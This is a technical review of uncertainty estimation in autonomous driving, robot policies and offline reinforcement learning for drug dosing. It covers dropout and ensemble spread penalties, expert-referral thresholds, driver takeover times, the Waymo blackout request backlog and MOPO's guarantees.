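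The two policies differ so much in uncertainty that the exact penalty weight λ hardly affects which has the lower total cost. At λ = 0.5, the total is about 0.33 for the penalised policy and 541 for the other. The penalised policy has the lower total at any λ above 0.08 / 1080.8, or about 0.00007. Training might still have failed with so small a weight, because λ also affects which policies training finds.

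Kahn and colleagues needed separate experiments with constant penalties to show that the spread itself mattered. Here the comparison without a penalty is enough. Adding the same penalty to every state would not change what the policy learns, so the benefit must come from differences in spread between states. But the policy that matched recorded trajectories reached 63.7% without using spread, against 69.1% for the comparable version of MPUR. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from staying close to what human drivers did, and penalizing dropout spread is one way to do that.

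MPUR uses spread only in training. While driving, the policy makes one quick calculation per step instead of repeated predictions, and it cannot abstain or hand over control. About a quarter of its drives failed, and Henaff and colleagues do not compare the spread in failed and successful drives. Their result is strong evidence that dropout spread can identify situations far from the recordings, but it doesn't show that high spread would have preceded the remaining crashes.

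The test itself causes some of those crashes, because a replayed car will drive straight into a vehicle that was not there in the recording. Sobal, Canziani and colleagues (2022), in *Separating the World and Ego Models for Self-Driving*, measured a crash rate of 25.2% for MPUR with replayed traffic. When learned policies drove the other cars and could react, the rate fell to 9.5% or 5.7%, depending on the policy.

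### The objection that dropout spread need not shrink

Osband is associated with the objection that dropout spread, unlike epistemic uncertainty, need not shrink as data accumulate. It goes back to his 2016 workshop note on "the dangers of dropout". A network with a single weight w is enough to show the problem. For an input x, dropout sets the output to zero with probability p, and otherwise returns wx / (1 − p), where the division keeps the average at wx. The variance is then

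p × (wx)² + (1 − p) × (wx / (1 − p) − wx)² = w²x² p / (1 − p).

The number of training examples does not appear in this formula, so more data can change the spread only by changing w, which settles at the value that best fits the data. Suppose the true rule is y = 2x, without noise. Training with dropout minimises the squared error averaged over the masks, (2x − wx)² + w²x² p / (1 − p), which is smallest at w = 2(1 − p). If p = 0.1, then w = 1.8. For x = 3, the average prediction is 5.4 with a standard deviation of 1.8, whether the network was trained on a hundred examples or a hundred million. In an ensemble of ordinary linear fits to bootstrapped noisy data, by contrast, a hundred times as many examples would cut the standard deviation to about a tenth.

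Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, prove a version of this for networks of any design. If the dropout rate is fixed, copying the whole dataset any number of times leaves the spread unchanged. They call the example somewhat contrived, but it means that a program relying on dropout will report the same uncertainty whether it has seen its evidence once or a thousand times.

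The spread of dropout predictions can also be too small. In an appendix to their work on Atari games, Osband and colleagues fitted a network to twenty noisy points with a gap in the middle. Predictions from different dropout passes were nearly identical wherever there were data, despite the noise, and in the gap their average went far outside the range of the data. Both problems follow if the spread depends mainly on the dropout rate and the fitted network, and only loosely on how much evidence supports a prediction.

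### Tuning the rate, or relying on the ranking

One reply is that the dropout rate should depend on the data. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept the criticism for a fixed rate, since the network could then reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which would worsen its fit. They let training choose the rate instead. One term in the training objective pulls the rate towards 50%, but they divide this term by the number of examples. As data accumulate, the term weakens and the need to fit the data pulls the rate down. Switching units fully on or off gives no gradient for adjusting the rate, so they use continuous multipliers between 0 and 1, mostly close to 0 or 1. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Gal's 2016 thesis, proves for linear regression that the best rate falls to zero as the data grow without limit.

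In a test on a noisy straight line, the learned dropout rates started near 50% with 10 examples and fell to between 20% and 40% with 10,000. In the one-weight formula, this would reduce the factor p / (1 − p) from 1 to between 0.25 and 0.67. The epistemic spread of the full network also fell. Gal and colleagues then applied the method to a simulated cart balancing a pendulum. The spread shrank as the cart gathered experience, but the cart earned about the same reward as an earlier version with a fixed rate of 10%.

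Learning the dropout rate can also be unreliable. *Deep Insights* describes a setting where the training objective favoured a rate of 50%, although the network predicted better with no dropout. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer add that nothing guarantees how quickly the tuned spread approaches the correct Bayesian answer.

MPUR kept its dropout rate fixed at 10% and still benefited, which suggests that a penalty only needs the spread to be larger for the actions it should discourage, whatever its absolute size. In the one-weight network, p / (1 − p) multiplies the variance of every prediction equally, so changing p does not change which predictions vary most. MPUR's normalisation then removes this shared factor. In the earlier example, a raw value of 16 with a training mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 gave U = 3, and doubling all three numbers still gives 3. In a deep network, changing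 the rate affects some inputs more than others, so the cancellation is only approximate.

There is also reason to expect predictions to vary more on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. As the one-weight calculation showed, the squared error averaged over dropout masks is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance across masks. Training therefore pushes the variance down only on the recorded examples. A single weight sets the spread for all inputs at once, but a large network can learn to make steady predictions on familiar inputs only. This is consistent with the result about copied data, because copying every recording keeps ordinary driving and rare merges in the same proportion, so the spread can still differ between them.

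The uncertainty costs of 1081.2 and 0.4 fit this reply well, but they show only that the spread separates wildly unfamiliar states from ordinary ones. The spread might still misorder two plausible manoeuvres, such as a common lane change and a rare one. MPUR also avoids the hardest part of the objection because it trains on a fixed set of recordings. In a vehicle that keeps learning as it drives, a spread that doesn't fall with experience could keep the penalty high long after the vehicle has learned to handle a situation. A fixed abstention limit on the raw spread has the same weakness, since the size of the spread then determines how often the system abstains.

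### Alternatives to dropout

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer recommend an ensemble in which each member's prediction is the sum of the outputs of a trainable network and its own fixed random network. Training makes the members' predictions agree where there is data, but the fixed networks keep them different elsewhere. Their experiments concern exploration in games and simple control tasks, not driving.

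Diehl, Sievernich and colleagues (2021) tested an ensemble on the same highway recordings in *UMBRELLA*. Their system simulates many possible futures while driving, averages the predicted rewards over the ensemble and plans its next action from them, rather than using a policy trained like MPUR's. A pessimistic version plans only with the network that predicts the lowest total reward. MPUR had the highest success rate on the highway, at 70%, compared with 60% for UMBRELLA and 53% for the pessimistic version. These results do not show that dropout is better than an ensemble, because the two systems also choose their actions in different ways.

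The pessimistic version changed lanes less often, and the replayed cars behind it often ran into it. In a separate simulated left turn across traffic, it succeeded in 50% of familiar scenarios and 53% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 63% and 43% for the standard version. Each group had 30 scenarios, so its lead in the unfamiliar ones amounts to three drives. The direction of that difference is still what one would expect if pessimism about the model helps mainly where the model lacks data.

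Another approach is to leave fewer errors for the policy to exploit. The traffic model in MPUR learns how the policy's own car responds to steering and acceleration, although a few equations describe this almost perfectly. Sobal and colleagues used those equations instead and trained a new policy. It crashed in 15.1% of drives with replayed traffic, compared with 25.2% for MPUR, and in about 1% when the other cars could react. They also added a penalty for leaving the road, but that penalty alone made no difference to MPUR in replayed traffic. Their lowest crash rate in replayed traffic, 13.2%, came from a planner with no uncertainty penalty. The planner assumes that other cars do not react, which is true in that test, and it needed about half a second of computation for each tenth of a second of driving.

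*Learning to drive from a world on rails* (2021) makes the same assumption about other traffic and models only how the controlled car responds. Policies trained this way clearly outperformed those trained with a full learned model of the world. The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a more recent method, AdaWM, which fine-tunes a pretrained model and policy to reduce the mismatch between them.

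None of these methods corrects a badly chosen cost function. Diehl and colleagues scored the recorded human drivers with a reward based on the costs used in MPUR. The humans averaged 1.46, compared with 1.78 for MPUR and 1.72 for UMBRELLA. Both systems were optimising this measure, yet they crashed in 30% and 40% of their drives. This is partly because the replayed cars do not react, but the reward also favours keeping to the centre of a lane more than human drivers do. A policy that optimises such a reward can drive unsafely even when all the model's predictions agree.

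## Driving and robot policies that ask for help when uncertain

MPUR uses spread only during training, so its policy cannot ask for help on the road. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) built a planner that checks for disagreement while the car is driving. The basic version only chooses paths more cautiously when its networks disagree. This was not enough in the hardest scenes, so they added a version that asks an expert driver for help. The paper covers every step from disagreement to a request for help, though its driving models are now old and were tested only in a simulator.

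### Several networks score each path

The method, robust imitative planning, learns from recordings of expert driving. Each network in an ensemble takes in the scene around the car and estimates how likely the expert would be to follow a given path over the next few seconds. The network works through the path one position at a time, predicting a normal distribution for each position from the scene and the earlier positions. It then multiplies the densities at the path's positions to get the path's likelihood. The logarithm of this likelihood, called the log-likelihood, is the path's score.

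The networks start from different random weights and train on different bootstrapped samples of the recordings. The spread is the variance of their scores for the same path:

u(path) = variance over the networks of log q(path | scene),

where q is the likelihood. In a street like those in the recordings, the networks give a path similar scores. At a roundabout, if the recordings contain none, each network extrapolates in its own way and the variance should rise.

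To choose a path, the planner combines the networks' scores into one and adds a term for how close the path ends to the goal. Filos and colleagues recommend either the average score or the lowest one, which makes a path only as good as the most pessimistic network predicts. Suppose three networks score two paths that end equally close to the goal:

| | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
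|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | −1 | −2 | −9 | −4 | −9 | 12.7 |
| Path B | −4 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −6 | 0.7 |

Averaging selects path A and the worst-case rule selects path B. But a single very low likelihood can still greatly lower an average of logarithms. If network 3 scored path A at −13, path A's average would fall to −5.3 and both rules would select path B. Neither rule subtracts a penalty for variance, which is used only to signal that the scene is unfamiliar.

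The planner gradually adjusts a path to raise its score, whereas the small drone and model car chose from a fixed list of manoeuvres. Filos and colleagues also tried having the planner choose from a list of 64 typical paths from the recordings. Planning was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but it did noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones, probably because the list often lacked the right path.

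### Hills, roundabouts and crashes

Filos and colleagues tested the planner on CARNOVEL, a benchmark they built in the driving simulator CARLA. The training recordings show CARLA's own rule-based autopilot driving in one town. The test tasks include hills, roundabouts and turns at unusual angles, none of which occur in the recordings. The car drives each task 10 times, and a drive succeeds only if the car reaches its destination without a collision or a traffic violation.

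| | Unusual turns (70 drives) | Hills (40) | Roundabouts (50) | Busy town (110) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Ensemble, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
| Ensemble, average score | 84% | 97.5% | 38% | 65% |
| Ensemble, worst score | 87% | 87.5% | 42% | 63% |

The planner that uses the best score is a useful control because it also has an ensemble, but it scores each path by whichever network rates that path highest. On the roundabouts it completed 3 drives out of 50, compared with 10 for the single network and 21 for the worst-case rule. The improvement in safety therefore depends on how the planner handles disagreement between the networks, not just on having several. The choice between the average and the worst score matters much less. Compared with using the worst score, averaging succeeded in four more drives on the hills and two fewer on the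 roundabouts.

Even the best planner failed in 29 of the 50 roundabout drives. The networks had all trained in a town without roundabouts, so they could all be wrong about the same path. Combining their scores more cautiously cannot make up for that missing training.

Filos and colleagues tested whether the ensemble's variance warns of a crash. For each model, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and recorded the uncertainty four seconds before impact. The ensemble's variance was a useful warning signal. A single network has no disagreement to measure, so they used how low a likelihood it assigned to its planned path, which did not detect the coming crashes. A network can assign a high likelihood to a path even in a scene unlike any in its training data.

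This result is more direct than MPUR's crash counts because it links the variance to particular failures. However, variance that is high before most crashes may also often be high during uneventful driving, which would make the car ask for help unnecessarily.

### Calling an expert above a threshold

AdaRIP, the version that asks for help, first chooses a path as before. If the variance of that path's score is above a threshold, the car asks the expert and follows the expert's path instead. The software stores this path as a new training example and updates the networks. More examples should reduce the disagreement, so the car should ask about similar scenes less often.

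Filos and colleagues set the threshold on separate validation data, based on the share of dangerous scenes they are willing to miss. If a designer has 50 recorded crashes and tolerates missing 10% of them, the threshold goes just below the sixth-lowest variance, which leaves five crashes undetected. The threshold also determines the number of false alarms. If the car checks the variance once a second and 1% of uneventful seconds are above the threshold, it makes up to 36 unnecessary requests an hour. To reduce that number, the designer has to accept more missed crashes or find a signal that better separates dangerous scenes from harmless ones. The car may also miss more than the tolerated 10% in kinds of scenes that are not among the recorded crashes, such as floods.

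The expert in the tests was again CARLA's autopilot. Success on the hardest tasks rose as the autopilot supplied more demonstrations, so the requests did collect useful examples. But an autopilot is never distracted and takes over immediately, so the tests didn't measure whether a person could have taken over in time. Filos and colleagues also warn that the method needs many demonstrations, and that updating the networks on new scenes can make them forget old ones.

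### Advice during training

In another approach, a car asks for help only while it is learning and then drives alone. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car to cross junctions without traffic lights. The car learned by trial and error from rewards and penalties. It controlled only its acceleration and braking, while a separate program steered. During training it could ask for advice from CARLA's Traffic Manager, a rule-based driver with access to every simulated vehicle's position.

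The car's network has several output heads on a shared body, like the game-playing program of Osband and colleagues. Each head predicts a range of possible returns, meaning total future rewards, for every action. In the more successful version, the epistemic uncertainty is the variance between heads of the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst returns in the range. The aleatoric uncertainty is the variance within the lower part of the range, after averaging over the heads. Suppose two heads each predict two low returns for the same action:

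| | Head 1 | Head 2 | Epistemic variance | Aleatoric variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar junction, blocked view | 0 and 10 | 0 and 10 | 0 | 25 |
| Unfamiliar junction, clear view | 2 and 2 | 8 and 8 | 9 | 0 |

At the first junction, both heads predict that the crossing could go well or badly, depending on what is behind the obstacle. At the second, each head predicts a definite result, but the two results differ. Abouelazm and colleagues let the car ask for advice in both situations. It asks when either variance exceeds its own threshold, a percentile of that variance's recent values.

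With a percentile threshold, the designer does not have to guess in advance how large a variance is too large. But the threshold depends only on the car's own recent variances. If it is set at the 90th percentile and the distribution of variances has stopped changing, the variance will exceed it about a tenth of the time, however well or badly the car drives. The designer therefore also needs to limit the total amount of advice.

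The length of each piece of advice mattered more than its mere availability. The table gives the share of successful test drives at junctions the car had not seen, without any expert to ask:

| Advice during training | Dense traffic | Densest traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 55% |
| One step at a time | 67% | 53% |
| Five steps, then five steps without requests | 74% | 61% |
| The same, but advice allowed for 75% of training instead of 50% | 64% | 47% |

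Advice for a single step did not help, perhaps because one correct braking action teaches little about crossing a junction. Too much advice left the car worse at driving alone than a car that had never received any. The gains of five to seven percentage points are about as large as the standard deviation between runs, and there were only three training seeds. Abouelazm and colleagues varied the length and total amount of advice, but their comparisons do not include the same amount given at random moments. Some of the gain may therefore come from seeing any expert driving rather than from asking at uncertain moments. The drone experiments with a constant penalty had tested for this kind of alternative explanation.

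In a final experiment, the trained car braked to a stop whenever its aleatoric variance was above the 90th percentile of values from a validation set. Success in dense traffic rose from 74% to 76%. With a different measure of disagreement between the heads, the car that could stop succeeded in 71% of drives, compared with 73% for the best version without stopping. Stopping is still a reasonable response to aleatoric uncertainty at a junction, because waiting a few seconds might reveal what is behind a parked lorry, while more training data would not.

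### Unfamiliarity measured from a single robot policy

Ensembles require a lot of compute when each member is a large model, such as a vision-language-action policy, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026) estimate epistemic uncertainty from one trained policy, without repeating its predictions. They compare the policy's internal representation of a new scene with its representations of its training scenes.

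For each pair of scenes, a similarity s runs from 0 for very different representations to 1 for identical ones. If there were only one training scene, the uncertainty of a new scene would be

u = 1 − s² / (1 + r),

where r is a small constant. With r = 0.001, a scene identical to the training scene has an uncertainty of about 0.001, one with a similarity of 0.5 has 0.75, and a completely different scene has 1. With many training scenes, the formula becomes

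u = 1 − sᵀ(K + rI)⁻¹s,

where s is now the list of similarities to all the training scenes, K is the table of similarities among them and I is the identity matrix. The table keeps several near-identical training scenes from counting as independent evidence. This is the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. It uses only the scenes, and no information about whether the robot succeeded in them.

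Keller and colleagues attached two such estimators to SmolVLA, a small policy of this kind. One takes its input from the part that processes images and language, and the other from the part that generates the movements. The team used ten simulated household tasks to compare both estimators with scores that require two separately trained policies. Three of the tasks were in the original training data, and the policy received demonstrations of the other seven in later rounds.

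In the referral test, the software handed the starting situations with the highest uncertainty to the supervisor, a stronger policy trained on demonstrations of every task. The supervisor succeeded in 78–81% of runs. The original policy succeeded in 24% of runs before the later demonstrations and in 47–53% after ten rounds of them. A referral score of 0 means the choice of situations was no better than random, and 1 means it was as good as possible in hindsight.

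| Uncertainty score | Policies needed | Rank correlation with task failure | Referral score, all situations | Referral score within each task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and language estimator | 1 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Movement estimator | 1 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Disagreement between two policies | 2 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Entropy of one policy's sampled movements | 1 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
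| Number of demonstrations of the task | none | 0.82 | 0.52 | not applicable |

The estimators match the disagreement between two policies with much less computation. Scoring 500 starting situations took 0.8 minutes with the image and language estimator (about 0.1 seconds each) and 38.8 minutes with the two policies (about 4.7 seconds each). A robot that has to decide while moving could not wait almost five seconds for each score.

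However, counting the demonstrations of each task works at least as well as any of the scores, so the comparison mainly tests whether a score separates trained tasks from untrained ones. That is useful where nobody can count the demonstrations, such as in a new kitchen, but it is much easier than predicting which runs of a familiar task will fail. For failures within a task after ten rounds, the AUROC was 0.61 for the movement estimator and 0.55 for the two policies. Chance explains part of this weak result, because 44% of the variation in success was between repeated runs from the same starting situation.

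The entropy of sampled movements is the measure closest to asking one model the same question repeatedly. Before the later demonstrations, it ranked tasks roughly by how little training data they had, with a correlation of 0.64. After ten rounds, when every task had some demonstrations, the correlation fell to 0.21, compared with 0.82 for the disagreement between two policies. Sampling one policy repeatedly detected large gaps in its training but missed smaller ones.

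Keller and colleagues also used the scores to decide which demonstrations to request. After 75 requests, the policy succeeded in 54.7% of runs with random requests, 61.9% with requests based on the disagreement between two policies, and 65.7% with requests based on the image and language estimator. All 75 of the estimator's requests brought new demonstrations, compared with an average of 69 for the two policies. Once a demonstration is in the training set, the uncertainty of its starting scene falls almost to zero. Osband objected to dropout at a fixed rate because the spread of its predictions is not guaranteed to shrink in this way.

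To create clearer differences within a task, Keller and colleagues altered the robot's inputs, for instance by rewording the instruction or blacking out the camera on the robot's wrist. They trained a new supervisor to handle these changes. Referral within tasks now worked much better, with a score of 0.46 for the movement estimator and 0.40 for the two policies. But the benefit depended on what the supervisor could do:

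- With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of runs and the original policy in none.
- With a strongly reworded instruction, they succeeded in 58% and 13%.
- With the target object partly hidden, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the original policy.

An unfamiliar input can also be harmless. Mild image noise raised the uncertainty of the wrist-camera input without reducing success. Asking for help is worthwhile only if the robot would probably fail and the helper would probably do better, and unfamiliarity is at most a rough sign that the robot would fail.

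Estimators that read each input separately might at least show the helper which input is faulty. When the robot's reported position was wrong by 3 centimetres, the estimator for that input detected every case, while the general image and language estimator did no better than chance. A technician could then check the position sensor, but Keller and colleagues have not tested such repairs, human helpers, or handovers in the middle of a run. In their referral tests, the supervisor always started from the beginning, with the robot at rest, which is far easier than taking over a car at speed.

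### Warning time and the driver's readiness

A driver who has been reading or watching a film needs time to look up, understand the traffic and act. Researchers usually measure this takeover time from the car's request until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and takes its overall figures from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, and study averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

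Filos and colleagues read their warning signal four seconds before a crash. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers about 111 metres in that time, and an average driver would use 76 of those metres before first touching the controls. That leaves 35 metres, or 1.3 seconds, to avoid the crash. McAllister and colleagues assumed that a human always prevents the crash once the car asks for help, so their percentages of averted crashes are upper limits.

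Some drivers also take much longer than average to take over, and they are most at risk. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers who had been reading took 3.6 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.8, so a driver one standard deviation slower than average needed 5.4 seconds. Older drivers in the same experiment averaged 4.3 seconds, although other studies found no difference by age. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, takeovers were slower when drivers held a device or did a visual task, and faster when the situation was urgent or the request included a sound or vibration.

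Most of these figures come from driving simulators, and times in real cars may differ. Liang and colleagues also calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds across 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers. A driver with too little time tends to overreact, so a quick first movement is not necessarily a good one.

A designer could lower the uncertainty threshold so that the car asks earlier, but drivers may take an early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues conclude that takeovers improve as the available time rises above what the driver needs, but get worse again if that time is unnecessarily long. They propose predicting how long the particular driver will need to take over and adding a margin. The car would then need to estimate both its own chance of failure and the driver's readiness. If it estimates that the driver needs six seconds and the danger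 is four seconds away, it has to slow down or stop by itself.

The UN regulation on automated lane keeping already requires the system to be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond properly to a request to take over. The system must also switch off films and other entertainment on the car's displays as soon as it issues the request. Stopping gives the driver more time, but a stationary car in a traffic lane is itself a hazard.

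### When a whole fleet asks at once

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). A driverless taxi can still ask a remote worker for help, but during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, too many asked at once.

The power cut affected nearly a third of the city and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the requests spiked, and the backlog delayed the answers. Waymo does not attribute the requests to disagreement between repeated predictions, so the case is evidence about the capacity to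 answer requests, not about using such disagreement to trigger them.

Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that its cars wait until a worker has dealt with their request, which normally happens quickly. It reported no notable problems for the first few hours, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose far above their usual number, and some cars stood still at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer, some of them for other reasons, such as ordinary congestion. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and workers had to retrieve it after the rest.

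The waiting cars delayed other people. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with autonomous vehicles that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire engine's route to a burning building. The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call, mostly on hold. City records do not clearly separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut, and the transport agency warns against drawing detailed conclusions from the records.

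Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose each of 829 cars asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds. Seven workers can just keep up, so a company with 20 has more than enough. If a power cut leads each car to ask ten questions an hour, 8,290 requests arrive in the first hour. The 20 workers can answer only 2,400 of them, which leaves almost 6,000 waiting.

The same thing could happen to any fleet whose cars ask for help when their uncertainty passes a threshold. When designers set that threshold using ordinary days, requests usually arrive at different times because each car meets a different odd situation. But a power cut, flood or earthquake puts all the cars in an unfamiliar situation together. An uncertainty measure that detects this distribution shift more reliably will cause more cars to request help at once.

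Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there need to ask less often. Both changes address a known problem, and an earthquake would raise different questions. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) quotes Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, who wants the government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Cars could also pull out of the traffic lane before asking, so that a slow answer would do less harm, but they would have to pull over in an unfamiliar scene without help.

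## Drug doses chosen with several sampled models of the patient

Unlike a car, which can pull over while it waits for help, a patient in intensive care needs a decision about every dose, and withholding a drug is also a decision. Researchers cannot let a program learn by trying doses on patients, but they can train it on hospital records, a method called offline reinforcement learning. The program receives a fixed set of past decisions, each recorded as the patient's state, the dose, the state some hours later and a reward, such as a point for survival. From these records it has to learn a policy that chooses a dose for every state.

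The riskiest doses are those that doctors rarely or never gave. A model of the patient still predicts their effects, and a policy that searches for the best prediction tends to choose doses whose benefits the model overestimates, just as the highway policy without a penalty chose actions that its model overestimated. This happens even if the model has no overall bias. Suppose 20 untried doses all have the same true benefit, and the model's prediction for each has a random error with mean zero and standard deviation 3. On average, the highest of the 20 predictions will be about 5.6 too high.

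### MOPO's penalised reward

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, turned the spread penalty into a general method for learning from fixed records. The name stands for model-based offline policy optimization. The method is now several years old, but medical studies have tried it and it comes with an explicit guarantee. The policy practises inside a model learned from the records, and for each dose a given in state s it receives the reward

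r(s, a) − λu(s, a),

where u estimates how wrong the model might be about what happens next.

The guarantee concerns the return, the sum of all rewards during treatment, in which each step counts γ times as much as the one before (γ is slightly below 1). Imagine following the policy inside the model for a few steps and then switching to the real patient. Moving the switch one step later replaces one real transition with a modelled one. The expected return changes only because the model's next state may be worth more or less than the real one. Adding up these changes over all the steps gives

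return in the model − true return = γ × total discounted error,

where the total covers the states and doses the policy meets inside the model.

Nobody knows the true value of each state, but it has limits. If every reward lies between 0 and r_max, the value of a state lies between 0 and c = r_max / (1 − γ). The error at one step is then at most c times the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and reality give to any event. Yu and colleagues require u to be at least this distance for every state and every dose. If that condition holds and λ = γc, then for any policy

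true return ≥ return in the model with penalised rewards.

A policy that scores well inside the model after the penalty must therefore do at least that well on real patients.

This formula's λ makes the penalty large. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, c is 10 and λ is 9. If the model's probabilities are wrong by up to 0.1, the penalty at every step is 0.9, almost as large as the maximum reward. Yu and colleagues instead let the user choose λ. On their standard benchmark, they used values from 0.5 to 5, with a practical estimate of u in place of the true bound.

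They also prove how good the learned policy must be compared with any alternative. Let E be the total discounted u that an alternative policy meets inside the model. The learned policy's true return is at least the alternative's true return minus 2λE. One λE is the penalty itself, and the other allows for the model underrating the alternative. With some invented numbers:

| Alternative policy | True return | λE | Resulting guarantee |
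|---|---|---|---|
| Usual practice | 6 | 0.25 | 5.5 |
| Moderate change | 9 | 1 | 7 |
| Radical change | 10 | 3 | 4 |

The learned policy would have a true return of at least 7, the highest of the three guaranteed minimums. So in theory, the penalty allows a policy to depart from usual practice when the gain is large enough to justify the uncertainty.

### When all the models share an error

The guarantee fails if u is smaller than the model's real error, and records cannot rule this out because they contain no outcomes for untried doses. Suppose u is the standard deviation of three models' predictions, and the models predict benefits of 7.8, 8 and 8.2 for a doubled dose whose true benefit is 2. Then u is only 0.16, so at λ = 5 the dose still scores 7.2. Lowering the score to the true benefit would take a λ of about 37, which would also rule out many good doses on which the models disagree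 by a normal amount.

Models trained on the same hospital's records can easily share an error. Doctors give higher doses of vasopressors, which raise blood pressure, to patients who look sicker, and those patients die more often. If the records leave out what the doctors saw at the bedside, every model may wrongly attribute some of the deaths to the drug. Adding more models, or more records of the same kind, would only make the predictions agree more closely on the wrong answer.

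### Predicted variance compared with disagreement

In their main experiments, Yu and colleagues used five networks that each predict a mean and a variance for the next state and reward. They set u to the largest of the five predicted standard deviations rather than to the networks' disagreement, and they acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. Kahn and colleagues had rejected this kind of estimate for their small vehicles because they considered it unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

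Yu and colleagues compared the two estimates on simulated walking and running robots. In the first two tasks below, the robot has the same goal as in the recordings. In the last two it has a new goal, which it has to learn from recordings of robots running straight ahead. The figures are average returns over six training runs:

| Task | Predicted standard deviation | Ensemble disagreement | No penalty |
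|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner, same goal | 6,406 | 6,449 | 6,409 |
| Walker, same goal | 1,916 | 1,924 | 1,421 |
| Two-legged runner, has to jump | 4,017 | 3,577 | −981 |
| Four-legged robot, has to run at 30 degrees | 2,531 | 2,256 | 19 |

On the familiar tasks, the two penalties did equally well, and for the runner neither did better than no penalty. On the new tasks, both did far better than no penalty, and penalising the predicted standard deviation did 12% better than penalising disagreement. Penalising the model's actual error, which can be measured only in a simulator, gave a score of 3,819 on the jumping task, so a more accurate error estimate u would probably not have helped much there.

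It is unclear why the predicted standard deviation did better. Taking the largest of the five values might have made it more cautious, but in a separate comparison the average worked just as well. The physics in these simulators is deterministic, so a network should learn a high variance mainly where its own predictions fit badly. Patients' responses also vary by chance, so a predicted standard deviation for them would combine aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and its advantage might disappear.

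On the standard benchmark, Yu and colleagues tried several values of λ and reported the one that performed best in the simulator. A hospital cannot test values on patients this way. MOPO also did badly when it learned from some recordings of a single half-trained policy. On one walking task it scored 18, where 100 is expert performance, while a method that stays close to the recorded actions scored 81. Yu and colleagues suspect that such recordings have too little variety for learning a good model. Hospital records could have the same weakness, since doctors follow shared guidelines.

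### HIV, chemotherapy and a small sepsis simulator

Yu and colleagues tested MOPO on one medical task, a simulator in which the policy sets the doses of two HIV drugs. MOPO's average return was 13,485, compared with 11,709 for a method without a patient model and 6,747 for the average recorded treatment. The best recorded treatment reached 15,986. The recorded treatments came from a program still learning by trial and error, so they covered a range of doses that no hospital would try on patients. Yu and colleagues also didn't test MOPO without the penalty on this task, so the results don't show whether the penalty helped.

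In *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2021), Shiranthika applied MOPO to the records of real colon cancer patients, combining it with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated value of actions that are missing from the data. Shiranthika compared the recommended doses with those the patients received and concluded that the system could support junior oncologists. But where the two doses differ, the records don't show whether the recommended dose would have been better or worse. Since both methods discourage unfamiliar doses, good results from the combination would also not show how much MOPO's penalty contributed.

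MOPO did poorly in a simple simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (Nie, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2022). The simulated patient has four vital signs, each at one of a few levels. At each step, the policy gives or withholds each of antibiotics, vasopressors and mechanical ventilation, so it has eight combinations to choose from. The patient dies if three vital signs are abnormal at once, and goes home when all four are normal while off treatment. In the harder version, the policy cannot see the patient's glucose level or whether the patient has diabetes.

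Nie and colleagues tried 81 combinations of settings for MOPO on records of 200 and 1,000 simulated patients. They had not expected it to do well, because its creators designed it for smoothly varying quantities such as the angle of a robot's joint. Its failure is therefore weak evidence against spread penalties in general, but it shows that a method with a proof and good results on robots can fail on a simple medical task.

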